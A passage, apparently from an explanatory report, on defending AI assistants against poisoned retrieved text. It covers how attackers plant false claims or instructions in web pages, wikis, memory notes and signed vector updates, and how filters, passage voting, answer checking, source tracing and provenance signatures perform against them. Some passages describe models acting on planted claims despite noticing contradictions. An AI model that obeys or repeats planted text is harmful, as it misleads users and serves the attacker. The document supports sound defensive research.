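One sale with a profit above $12 would cover the cost of the sixty-day example, or one buyer for every 18,400 answers. Companies already spend heavily on being found, and Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $80 billion a year for the search optimization industry.

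Microsoft's February 2026 report on AI Recommendation Poisoning gives direct evidence that ordinary businesses want this kind of influence. Its security researchers found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, and some included whole paragraphs of advertising.

The companies worked in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. Microsoft describes them all as real businesses rather than criminals. Free tools, marketed as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", generate the buttons, so the companies didn't need technical skill.

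Microsoft didn't measure how many people clicked or how many later answers changed, and it notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The method also has a much smaller reach than a shared page, because q is only the number of relevant questions one person asks. If companies go to this trouble to influence one user at a time, a Reddit thread that thousands of people's assistants read should appeal to them even more. This is an inference about motive, and the report contains no evidence that these companies planted text on shared pages.

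### What review costs

Reviewers have to check good edits to find the bad ones. Editors reverted 9.5% of edits in the 2024 figures on Wikimedia Phabricator, so someone checking every edit would look at ten or eleven for each one reverted. Assuming each check takes a minute, a reviewer would spend more than ten minutes to remove a sentence that may have taken one minute to write.

A minute may not be enough to spot a hoax, either. Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. People were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to trust well-formatted articles. Software got 86% on the same pairs, partly because it also used the article creator's editing history and how often other articles had mentioned the subject.

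Review takes much less work when software can check text against a list, but no such list exists for made-up restaurants. RetractionBot compares Wikipedia's citations with a database of retracted papers and marks the matches. Shi and colleagues found that editors fixed marked citations sooner.

The operator of an assistant can pay for review instead. By Zhang and colleagues' count, checking every piece of user-generated content with a language model would add 2.1 model calls per question in Co-STORM. The 60,000 questions in the worked example would need 126,000 extra calls. At an assumed hundredth of a cent per call, these would cost $12.60, almost exactly what the attacker spent.

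But the attacker needs only one topic, so the operator has to screen all of them. If people ask about 10,000 topics that often, the checks cost $126,000 every sixty days, even if no one is attacking. That might still be a small part of what the operator spends answering those 600 million questions.

Waiting may be the easiest defense against frontrunning. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each copy for a day before release and applying any reverts that trusted editors make in the meantime. By their figures, a one-day delay would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. They also suggest copying articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when to edit. Neither measure helps with a false sentence that nobody notices for a year, and the delay also holds back correct updates. That hardly matters for an article about a medieval war, but an assistant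 that answers questions about today's news needs updates sooner.

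## Can an assistant filter or outvote planted text?

If planted text stays in its source, an assistant's operator can still try to keep it from changing the answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, groups the options by stage: retrieving text, re-ranking the results, writing the answer, and afterwards tracing a bad answer to its source.

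The choice of retriever affects how likely planted text is to appear in the results. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, planted false passages in 432 set-ups. Compared with keyword search, retrieving through links between documents made a planted passage 17 percentage points less likely to appear, and searching by meaning made it 4 points less likely. Their passages opened with the wording of the question, which makes them easier for keyword search to find, so the differences might be smaller for other planted text.

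### Screening the retrieved text

A filter can check each retrieved passage before the model sees it. The InceptionRAG paper by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compares several filters on the same attacks. Gemini-2.0-Flash read ten passages per question, two of them planted. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on Natural Questions.

| Filter | What it removes | Planted instruction | PoisonedRAG | InceptionRAG |
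|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 55% | 32% | 88% |
| AVFilter | Passages that get an unusual share of the model's attention | 9% | 17% | 72% |
| FilterRAG | Passages packed with words from the question | 0.3% | 3% | 41% |
| RAGForensics | Passages that a language model judges likely to cause a wrong answer | 0.1% | 9% | 48% |
| RAGDefender | Groups of passages that closely resemble each other | 20% | 1% | 29% |

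RAGForensics, which uses a language model as the judge, stopped almost every planted instruction. It missed more of the plain false claims. About half of the InceptionRAG attacks still worked, probably because neither of the two planted documents states the false answer. The three kinds of attack ranked in the same order on HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

The simpler filters are unreliable because they depend on one feature of the attack. FilterRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 32% to 3% on Natural Questions, but only from 51% to 37% on MS MARCO. A perplexity filter would have backfired in the WARP tests.

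When a filter blocked InceptionRAG, the attack could adapt by trying up to ten other pairs of endings, which makes these numbers a little unfair to the filters. But the table counts only successful attacks, so a filter could score just as well while discarding most of the genuine passages.

### Models that refuse planted instructions

Recent models also resist many planted instructions without a filter. In tests by Nakibly and Babo and by Khodayari and colleagues, most models ignored nearly all the instructions that people had planted on GitHub and the web, though little of that text was written to target these models. But in Zhurekbay and colleagues' comparison, a direct instruction to give a false answer worked more than half the time on GPT-5.5.

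The content of the instruction probably explains part of this gap. An order to send someone a password is suspicious wherever it appears, while an order about how to answer the user's question looks much more like the job the model is already doing.

A model that refused every planted instruction would still have to decide which statements to believe. CorruptRAG, which contains no instructions, only a claim that the right answer is out of date, fooled GPT-5.5 even more often than the direct instruction did. To reject a false opening date for a bridge, for example, the model needs evidence against it from its training or from the other passages.

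### Answering from each passage separately

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which uses the other passages in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee. In this *isolate-then-aggregate* method, the model answers the question from each passage separately, and the system then combines the answers. In the Copilot tests, Eve could use her report to tell the assistant to ignore Alice's because the model read both at once. With isolation, a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

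For a multiple-choice question, the system can simply take a vote. Suppose the attacker controls m of the k passages. Changing one passage can at most take a vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. The leading answer therefore still wins if

lead > 2m.

For example, if seven of ten passages support one answer, two support another and one doesn't answer the question, the lead is 5.

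| | Leading answer | Runner-up | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Worst case with m = 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Worst case with m = 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The answer is safe at m = 2, since 5 is more than 4, but not at m = 3, since 5 is less than 6.

The same arithmetic works backwards from the tally after any attack, which is the only one an operator sees. If a tally of 7 to 2 includes at most two planted votes, the original passages would have chosen the same answer. The operator can't learn m from this rule, though, and the original passages may still be wrong.

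An attacker who can only add passages is weaker, because each new passage pushes out the lowest-ranked one instead of one the attacker picks. For this case, Xiang and colleagues count only the votes of the passages that remain and require a lead of more than m. In the example, if the three lowest-ranked passages were the two that voted for the runner-up and the one without an answer, the remaining vote would be 7 to 0, and three planted passages couldn't overturn it.

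Written answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear often enough. The model then writes the final answer using only those keywords. With the default settings for short answers, if all ten passages yield an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two of the answers, so this version drops a false name that appears in only one planted passage. The other version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each next token and picks the token with the highest total.

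To prove that an answer is safe, Xiang and colleagues work out every set of keywords that the attacker could cause to survive. They count the question as *certified* only if the model answers correctly from all of them. With one planted passage out of ten, Mistral-7B and the keyword version gave these results on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events:

| | Ordinary system | RobustRAG |
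|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, nothing planted | 69% | 71% |
| Questions certified correct | None | 38% |
| PoisonedRAG success rate | 80% | 15% |
| Planted instruction success rate | 66% | 15% |

The keyword version took about three to four times as long as the ordinary system on these questions.

The 38% holds even against an attacker who knows the whole defence, because the proof covers any text the attacker could write. Xiang and colleagues wanted a proof because many earlier defences did well in tests but failed against attacks designed to beat them. But certifying a question requires clean passages and the right answer. Researchers have these for a benchmark, but an assistant in use doesn't, so it can't tell a user whether their question is one of the 38%.

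### Keeping the passages that agree

Reducing an answer to keywords throws away a lot of detail. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use the separate answers only to decide which passages to keep:

1. The model answers the question from each passage. The system drops passages that yield "I don't know".
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks the ones that contradict each other.
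3. The system finds the largest group of passages with no contradictions between them. If two groups tie, it picks the one with the higher-ranked passages.
4. The model reads that group together and writes the final answer.

For ten passages, this takes up to eleven calls to the language model and 45 comparisons by the smaller model. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with one planted instruction in either the first or the last of ten passages. The scores are the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions and a grade out of 100 for short biographies.

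| | Questions: clean | Planted first | Planted last | Biographies: clean | Planted first | Planted last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67 | 31 | 41 | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| RobustRAG | 60 | 58 | 59 | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66 | 60 | 65 | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost no performance when there is no attack, and it does far better than RobustRAG on biographies because the model still reads whole passages. For longer lists of results, Shen and colleagues have a variant that draws 20 small random samples from 50 passages, favoring the higher-ranked ones, and compares the resulting answers. On a cleaned-up set of questions where every passage was relevant, this variant still performed decently when the attacker controlled the lowest-ranked 40% of passages.

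The guarantee may require a more accurate contradiction checker than the one tested. Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen group very probably contains no planted text if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages, there are enough passages, and the checker rarely makes mistakes. With b genuine passages, the chance of wrongly marking two genuine answers as contradictory must be below μ/b, where μ is less than ½. That means below about 6% for eight genuine passages and about 3% for sixteen. The checker got about 91% right on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests also count other kinds of mistakes, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that the checker's error rate is far below the limit.

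The experiments used common attacks, not text written to fool the contradiction checker. InceptionRAG comes closer to testing this weakness because its two planted documents don't openly contradict anything. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran ReliabilityRAG's filter against it, the attack succeeded 57% of the time on Natural Questions, 79% on HotpotQA and 76% on MS MARCO. If both documents pass the filter, the model reads them together in the last step and can make the false deduction.

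Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' own defence, HODOR, has the model answer from each document separately and takes the majority answer, much like the simplest version of RobustRAG. This works against InceptionRAG because neither planted document gives the model the false answer by itself. HODOR lowered the attack's success rate on all three question sets, but accuracy without an attack dropped markedly on HotpotQA. The team designed HODOR for this one attack. An attacker who knew about it could go back to planting several documents that each state the false answer, and each would count as a vote.

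### When the votes mislead

The lead rule treats each passage as a separate vote, so m has to include every passage whose claim came from the attacker. Suppose four passages give the true opening date of a bridge. An attacker plants a false date on a website and in a Wikipedia article, and four bloggers copy it in good faith. The false date wins 6 to 4, although the attacker wrote only two of the passages.

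Databases can mislead in the same way. In Pereira and colleagues' 432 set-ups, adding a clean second database pushed the planted passages down the results, but poisoning the second database too moved them almost as far back up. An operator who adds sources to outvote planted text therefore has to find ones that don't copy each other, and the text alone often doesn't show whether they do.

Voting can fail when few genuine passages answer the question. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary system that was asked how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had. It retrieved two planted passages that gave the answer as five. One genuine passage mentioned a catchphrase from the show, and the others were about pepper spray, which is also called "OC". None of the genuine passages gave a number, so the wrong answer would have won a vote 2 to 0.

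This may be why RobustRAG did much worse when Wei and colleagues retested it. With Llama-3.1-8B and nothing planted, it lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 79% to 56%. Xiang and colleagues had used the top ten Google results, whereas Wei and colleagues retrieved five passages from a fixed corpus, and fewer of those are likely to contain the answer. RobustRAG's default rule may also have contributed. It keeps any keyword that appears in a fifth of the separate answers, so with five answers or fewer, one planted passage can get its keyword through. It isn't clear whether Wei and colleagues kept that setting.

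Voting also fails when no passage contains the whole answer. If someone asks which of two bridges opened first, and each passage gives the date of only one, the model has to answer "I don't know" for every passage. HODOR's trouble with HotpotQA comes from questions like this. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and voting on each. That should work for two bridges, but it is harder when a later question depends on the answer to an earlier one.

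With recommendations and long reports, sources can disagree about what to include without any of them being wrong. Shen and colleagues argue that a planted text has to contradict the genuine ones to have any effect. That is plausible for a question with one right answer, such as which sedan sells best in the United States, but less so for the invented restaurant near Austin, which contradicts nothing. A checker that treats different recommendations as compatible will keep the invented restaurant, while one that treats them as contradictory will also find contradictions between the genuine lists.

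Keyword voting would probably drop the invented restaurant because only one page mentions it, but it would also drop a good new restaurant for the same reason. The biographies in these tests are longer than one-line answers, but each covers a single person. Nobody has shown that the guarantee holds for a research report built from dozens of pages about different subjects.

### Checking a candidate answer

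An assistant can also check its first answers against more evidence before it replies. ShieldRAG first discards passages that share too few or suspiciously many words with the question. The model writes a candidate answer from each remaining passage. For each candidate, the system searches the corpus again with a question about that answer, leaving out the passages it has already used. The model then summarizes the well-supported evidence, writes down what it learned about the subject in training, and answers from both.

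Wei and colleagues tested this on *mixed poisoning*, in which the planted documents for one question can come from three different attacks: PoisonedRAG, AuthChain and SentAttack, which tunes sentences so that a document ranks higher. With five planted documents per question and Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks succeeded this often:

| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88% | 64% | 66% |
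| TrustRAG | 21% | 13% | 14% |
| ShieldRAG | 14% | 5% | 10% |

TrustRAG, an earlier defence, removes groups of suspiciously similar passages and compares the rest with the model's own knowledge. It makes three model calls per question and takes about twice as long as an ordinary system. ShieldRAG makes nine calls and takes 4.6 to 4.9 times as long. The two did about equally well when PoisonedRAG was the only attack, so ShieldRAG's extra calls help mainly against mixtures of attacks.

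These results look less impressive when compared with those of a model that retrieves nothing. The next table shows the same model's share of correct answers.

| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval at all | 56% | 81% | 82% |
| Ordinary system, nothing planted | 55% | 79% | 89% |
| Ordinary system, five planted | 10% | 30% | 36% |
| ShieldRAG, nothing planted | 63% | 87% | 90% |
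| ShieldRAG, five planted | 57% | 77% | 80% |

Under this heavy attack, ShieldRAG was about as accurate as the model answering from memory, which is still a big improvement on 10% to 36%. But Llama can already answer most of these questions, so it can fall back on memory. With *The O.C.*, the second search found nothing useful, and the model answered from memory that there were four seasons. It couldn't do that for a restaurant that opened last month. When Wei and colleagues left out the written summary of what the model remembers, accuracy on Natural Questions with five planted documents fell from 77% to 68%.

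Without an attack, ShieldRAG was usually at least as accurate as the ordinary system. In the worst case, with Mistral-Nemo-12B and a different retriever, its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 79% to 70%.

Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the word filter works. GPT-4o rewrote the planted documents to pass it, with up to ten attempts per question. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the attack's success rate rose from 20% to 27%, and the average number of planted documents that passed the first filter rose from 1.1 to 2.3. Wei and colleagues did not test a stronger attacker who could learn from the final answers or plant extra documents designed to turn up in the second search. The second search seems like an obvious place to attack, because it already returned planted text for 65% of the questions after the rewriting.

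### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Defences will miss some planted text, and the operator then has to find it. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, a method that tries to identify the exact words responsible. The system saves the question, the answer and the passages the model read. When a user or a monitoring tool reports a bad answer, the method picks out suspicious stretches of text, hides one, and runs the same question again. If the bad answer goes away, the hidden words probably helped cause it. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it can work with closed models.

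Finding the exact words is useful because one false sentence may sit in a long passage that is otherwise fine. Deleting the whole passage loses good information, but if the sentence stays in, it can turn up again when someone rebuilds the index. Cui and Liu tested the method on two question sets, six models and five kinds of poisoning attack. They report that, of the methods they compared, it had the best overall balance between finding the planted words and not flagging harmless ones.

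Hiding text and rerunning the question shows what influenced the answer, not whether it was false. If an assistant correctly says that a bridge opened in 1928, hiding that date may change the answer too. Someone has to know that the answer was wrong before the search starts, and perhaps nobody will if the planted text invents a restaurant or alters a sales figure. Cui and Liu also assume that the people reporting bad answers are honest. A company could report a true but unwelcome answer about its product in the hope that the operator deletes the source.

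An attacker who expects this kind of search can plant more text instead of disguising it better. If three passages give the same false date, hiding any one of them may leave the answer unchanged. The method would then have to try hiding them in combination, and ten suspicious stretches can be combined in 1,023 ways. Cui and Liu limit the number of reruns and use clues from the answer to choose which stretches to hide.

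How an operator can use the result depends on who controls the source. Cui and Liu assume that the operator can edit the corpus and rebuild the index, which is realistic for a company's manuals. The operator of an assistant that searches the web can block a Reddit comment for its own users but can't delete it, and other assistants will still retrieve it.

The text that caused the bad answer may not be the text the attacker wrote, either. In the Copilot example, tracing the answer back would lead only to Bob's planning document unless there was a record of where Bob got the figures.

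## What can provenance records and signatures prove about a retrieved page?

*Provenance* is a record of who wrote a text, when, and how it has changed since. Bob's planning document had no such record for the false sales figure. A *digital signature* is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key approved exactly these bytes, so an attacker can't secretly alter a signed text or record. But a false statement can have a complete history and a valid signature.

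Researchers have studied attacks on stored text much more than ways to protect it. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 attack papers start with the source, but only four of the 56 defence papers do. Two of those four deal with provenance, and the other two trace bad answers to the passages that caused them.

### Hashes and signatures

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits. Changing a single character produces a very different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody has found two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

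A signature adds a publisher to the fingerprint:

1. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key.
2. The publisher's software hashes the text and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash.
3. The reader's software hashes the copy it received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

A signature check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the signed text or signed it with a different key. The reader needs a reliable way to learn who owns the public key, which usually means trusting an organisation that issues certificates.

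A hash without a signature is enough to show that content hasn't changed, if the reader gets the hash from someone they trust. Carlini and colleagues recommended this for image datasets that list only web addresses, because an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace the pictures. The check is very strict, since even resizing an image or saving it in another format changes the hash. Of 2.9 million images still online about five years after a dataset's first download, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Web pages would probably match even less often, because a new advertisement or comment also changes the bytes, so hashes suit a finished manual or a fixed revision of an article better than a live page.

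A retrieval system cuts a page into chunks, and the operator can't check a signature on the whole page against a single chunk. They have to either check the signature before cutting the page and store the result with each chunk, or sign each chunk separately.

### A valid signature on a false sentence

A signature can show who published a page and whether its text is what the publisher released, but not whether the text is true.

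Suppose Wikipedia signed every article revision, and a new account called BridgeFan88 added the false claim that the Elm Street bridge failed its safety inspection. The hash matches, the signature comes from Wikipedia's key, and the record gives the correct account name and time. Every cryptographic check passes because the checks verify that the record of the edit is authentic, not whether the claim is true.

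If BridgeFan88 also signed the edit with a personal key, readers would learn that the same key holder made the account's other signed edits. They still wouldn't learn who the key holder is, and anyone can create a new key in seconds for free.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) designed *content credentials*, the main standard for signed media, to attach a signed history to a photo, video or document. C2PA (2025) explains in a white paper that credentials do not indicate whether that history is true. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, trust decisions are based on the signer's identity.

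### What publishers and programmers already sign

In earlier guidance, C2PA treated text as a format that couldn't carry a content credential, so publishers had to store the credential separately. A later version of the standard embeds the credential in the text itself. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, explain that it uses Unicode's 256 variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between forms of a symbol. Each selector represents one possible byte value, and the credential survives copying and pasting. They also point out that this breaks Unicode's rules for these characters. Version 2.4 adds two more methods, one for web pages and one for structured text files, according to the software package *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

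Some systems now remove hidden text before a model reads a page, because attackers hide instructions there. Such a filter could also delete a credential stored in hidden text. The page would then look unsigned, and an assistant that refused all unsigned pages could read very little of the web.

Constable and Hadley suggest that the European Union's AI Act may be driving the work on text, because Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content. That mark would be little help to an assistant in detecting planted text, since even an accurate summary would need it if a model wrote it, while a lie typed by a person would not.

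Signatures are more common in software. Programmers can sign their commits (saved changes to code), and GitHub displays a "Verified" badge on them. When a maintainer merges a change through the website, GitHub signs the merge with its own key, no matter how briefly the maintainer reviewed the change.

A *build attestation* is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package. The SLSA framework sets levels of assurance for these statements. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues short-lived certificates tied to an email account or an automated workflow and records each signature in a public log. The main package sites for JavaScript and Python accept attestations but don't require them for every package.

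Attestations help when someone steals a project's publishing password and uploads a package from their own computer, because that package lacks the project's usual attestation. They wouldn't have helped with the fake package in Shmueli's test, because an attacker who owns a package can build it in the approved way and attest to it honestly.

Wikis keep detailed provenance records that don't depend on readers checking signatures. Every Wikipedia revision has a number, an author's account name, a time and a permanent address. Readers have to trust the Wikimedia Foundation's database, but that is rarely the weak point, because an attacker with a free account can openly add a false sentence without forging the history.

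### Signed records in a company's index

Companies can enforce stricter rules because they decide what goes into their own indexes. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a simple rule of this kind on the United Kingdom's building guidance. A manifest listed the hash of every official document, and the system filtered out retrieved chunks that came from anything else. Without a defence, five planted passages per question made the system give the attacker's value, such as a wrong width for an escape stair, for 33 of 150 questions.

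In the main configuration, the filter blocked the attack without a measurable loss of accuracy on clean questions, though it passed the accuracy test by only 0.36 percentage points. A variant that handled the index differently lost 32 points. Set-ups with a second model that checked answers against their cited evidence also had low attack success rates, but they refused 69% to 80% of the questions under attack and lost up to 74 points of accuracy on clean ones.

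The filter checked a document's source but not its content, so it couldn't distinguish a forged amendment from a real one that nobody had registered yet. It also let some text from unregistered documents through. The software, LightRAG, builds a network of the things mentioned in its documents and writes a description of each, but the descriptions don't record which document they came from. When He left a genuine amendment off the manifest, its wording still reached the model through these descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases. Planted text also reached the model this way.

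*RAGShield* (2026), a defence for government question-answering systems, also keeps documents without a valid signature out of the index. The paper proves that this check alone can't stop an insider who is allowed to sign. In the Copilot example, Eve could sign her false sales report with her own valid key. To keep that report out of Bob's answer, the company would also need a rule that a sales figure is official only if it is signed with Alice's key or the finance department's.

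Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, found another gap while studying signed updates for small offline devices. Each update contains text and ready-made vectors, because computing vectors on the device is slow. A Raspberry Pi 5 took about 29 minutes to compute them for 950 passages. A dishonest publisher can send harmless text with vectors that place it close to questions it doesn't answer, and the text still passes review and the signature is still valid.

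The device can recompute the vectors, but different hardware gives slightly different numbers, so a simple check has to allow some difference. Suppose the right passage lies at an angle of 40° from the question and the nearest wrong passage at 43°. If the check accepts a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the supplied vector and the recomputed one, the attacker can turn the wrong passage's vector by up to 3.6°. It then lies at 39.4° and ranks first. In general, the attack works if

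θ_wrong − θ_right < arccos τ,

where the two θs are the passages' angles from the question and τ is the lowest similarity the check accepts.

Most of these gaps are small. With a tolerance based on the difference between the compressed and full versions of one small embedding model, 98% to 100% of questions were exposed. On the Raspberry Pi, an attack within that tolerance cut correct answers from 75% to 39%. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis removed this weakness by rounding vectors to coarse codes and having the device keep only codes it had computed itself. The method accepted every honestly computed vector they sampled on three kinds of hardware. While the check ran, the language model on the same device generated text 23% to 31% more slowly.

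A company that computes its own vectors from signed text doesn't have this problem at first, but someone could tamper with the vectors later. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) proposes signing each vector as soon as the embedding model produces it and checking the signature at every retrieval. If the check fails, the system raises an alarm, removes the vector and rebuilds it from the source text.

### When an assistant rewrites the text

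Provenance is easy to lose when a model summarises a text. The summary is new, and the assistant is its genuine author.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, tested signatures on the notes that agents save for later sessions. Signing every note stopped one of three attacks. It did not stop the attack in which the agent read untrusted text, wrote a summary and signed the summary itself. MemLineage also records which earlier notes influenced each new one. If an outside text strongly influenced a note, the note inherits that text's low trust, and software refuses sensitive actions, such as payments, that are based on the note. This stopped all three attacks and added less than a millisecond per operation.

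Those tests used scripted attacks instead of a live model. In another test with a live model and deliberately weak protections, all six banking attacks succeeded with signatures alone and none succeeded with MemLineage.

The method depends on measuring influence correctly. In one of Ouyang and Hou's scenarios, the first link in a chain of summaries has a measured strength of 0.9, and each later link is 0.7 times as strong as the one before. The fifth link's strength is therefore 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, so if the system ignores links below 0.3, the low-trust label does not reach the fifth summary. A lower cut-off would keep the label but also attach it to more harmless notes.

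*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that a system has to attach a text's origin when it writes the text, and that rewriting must never raise the text's trust level. Under these rules, only independent trusted sources or the user's approval of a particular action can raise it. An automated check found no violations in any of the 3,270 states of a simplified model. That result covers actions but not biased answers, which the paper leaves out of scope, so a false restaurant tip could still reach the user, with its origin shown.

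### Simpler rules based on provenance

An operator can do a lot with a plain record of authors, dates and editing rights, even if nobody has signed it.

*Pinning* means reading one fixed revision of a page until someone approves a newer one. German Wikipedia does something similar by default, showing visitors the latest version that an experienced editor has checked. But these editors are checking for obvious vandalism, so a politely worded false sentence might pass. On wikis without such reviews, the operator has to review new revisions.

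An operator can also hold back new edits for a set time, such as the one-day delay that Carlini and colleagues suggested as a defense against frontrunning. The right delay depends on who does the checking. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose automated checks take seconds. New text is retrievable at once, but a separate timer hides it if the checks haven't finished by a deadline. Unchecked text stays visible for at most T + δ, where T is the deadline and δ is the time the system takes to hide the text.

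They tested a one-second deadline while the checker had a backlog:

| Rule for new text | Planted text retrieved (median) | Wait before honest text appears |
|---|---|---|
| Show it with no check | 49 times | None |
| Show it at once, check later | 34 times | Almost none |
| Show it at once, hide it at the deadline | 7 times | Almost none, but it may vanish for a time |
| Check it first | Never | 6.3 seconds |

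In the third case, all six honest texts disappeared before the checker reached them, and those that came back had typically been gone for about five seconds. The table also assumes a perfect checker. Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested a real one, which wrongly rejected 65 of 320 honest items. It caught 125 of 128 planted texts of the kind it was built for, but only 4 of 64 of another kind. A planted text that passes the check stays in the index after the deadline.

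Another option is to label each chunk by who *could* have written it: staff only, invited outsiders, or anyone. The operator doesn't have to identify the author or judge the text. The label has to apply to chunks rather than whole sites because one page may contain a company's instructions and a stranger's comment below them.

It is harder to decide what to do with the label. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a memory system that adds a bonus for trusted text to each item's similarity score. An untrusted item outranks a trusted one only if its similarity is higher by more than

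0.7 × w_trust / w_similarity,

where the two w's are the weights the system gives to trust and similarity, and 0.7 is the difference between the two trust levels.

The product's original weights were 0.15 and 0.60, which gives a threshold of 0.175. The attack cut correct answers from 85% to 30%. The planted memories repeated the wording of the question and had an advantage of 0.32, well above the threshold, so the bonus brought correct answers back to only 32%. With weights of 0.35 and 0.45, the threshold rose to 0.544 and accuracy recovered to 48%. But in another test, where the true evidence came from an untrusted source, the stronger weights excluded all of it, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%.

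Karunanidhi instead proposes a quota on the number of places untrusted text can fill. Nobody has tested it, and its effect would depend heavily on the number chosen. In the undefended attack, three planted memories took three of the fifteen places, so a quota of three would have changed nothing. For an agent that reads the web, excluding all untrusted text would remove many pages, about a fifth of those retrieved in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

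Barring low-trust text from triggering actions is less restrictive than barring the assistant from reading it. The assistant can still read and summarise a stranger's bug report, but the software won't let it open private files or send a message because of the report. Software outside the model should enforce this rule, because a warning label in the prompt may not be enough. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *Cordon-MAS* that models can notice a contradiction in retrieved text and still act on the planted claim.

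Operators can also lower their trust in new accounts and new domains. An account's age is easy to check, but an attacker can register accounts early and wait. Zhemao, who invented medieval Russian history on the Chinese Wikipedia for about ten years, would have passed this check. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can also buy an expired domain that older pages still link to. However, a recent registration date may reveal the purchase.

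### Wikimedia's credibility signals

Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's data service for companies, supplies much of this information along with Wikipedia's text. Its *What are Credibility Signals* explains that the signals turn the context editors use into data and aren't filters, rankings or judgements of truth. They include whether an editor has advanced rights, which typically indicates that other editors trust them, according to Wikimedia Enterprise (2023).

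The most useful signal here is probably *revert risk*, the estimated probability that editors will undo a revision. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that customers use it to decide whether to take the latest edit or wait for the next one. An operator could then hold back only the risky edits. But the score may be low for a plausible lie that most editors would leave alone.

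*Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) defines two more scores: *reference need*, the share of sentences missing a citation, and *reference risk*, the share of references that aren't authoritative. Adding a false sentence with a citation slightly improves an article's reference need score. If 10 of its 40 sentences lack a citation, the new sentence lowers the share from 25% to 24.4%.

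The second score might not reveal the lie either. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models*, this score combines all the references on a page into one number, partly based on how likely each cited domain is to survive. Suppose the score were a simple average, and an article had 49 references with a risk of 0.01 each. Adding a reference with a risk of 0.9 would raise the average only to about 0.03. A separate score for each reference would be far more useful against planted text.

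Wikimedia's *WikiSignals.org* describes a website that gives registration dates and reliability ratings for over 70,000 sites, while English Wikipedia's list of rated sources covers only a few hundred. A week-old domain is unlikely to be among the 70,000, but so are millions of honest websites, so a missing entry is weak evidence against a site. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, present a model that rates cited domains in any language, which could help smaller Wikipedia editions that have no such list.

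Wikimedia has also planned a flag for breaking news. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Breaking News {Content Integrity}*, it would at first mark only new articles, for 24 hours. The false report of Altman's death was in an existing biography, so the flag would not have marked it.

The published evaluation of the reference scores covers only Wikipedia articles. In a random sample, the reference-need score fell from about 0.59 in 2010 to 0.39 in 2020, and reference risk stayed below 1%. Wikimedia Enterprise doesn't report testing whether an assistant that uses the signals repeats fewer false claims.

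### One false edit under each control

The table follows BridgeFan88's sentence about the failed inspection. In this example, the account is two days old, the sentence cites a website registered a week ago, and an editor removes the sentence after three days. An assistant with no controls could retrieve it during those three days.

| Control | Result | Legitimate text lost or delayed |
|---|---|---|
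| Hash of the current revision | Missed | None |
| Wikipedia's signature, if it had one | Missed | Pages from sites that don't sign |
| Pinning to a reviewed revision | Caught, unless the reviewer approves it | All updates since the last review |
| Holding back edits for one day | Delayed, then retrievable for two days | Every correct update, for a day |
| Holding back edits for one week | Caught | Every correct update, for a week |
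| Label for text anyone can edit | Missed, if the label has no effect on ranking | None |
| Excluding text anyone can edit | Caught | All of Wikipedia and Reddit |
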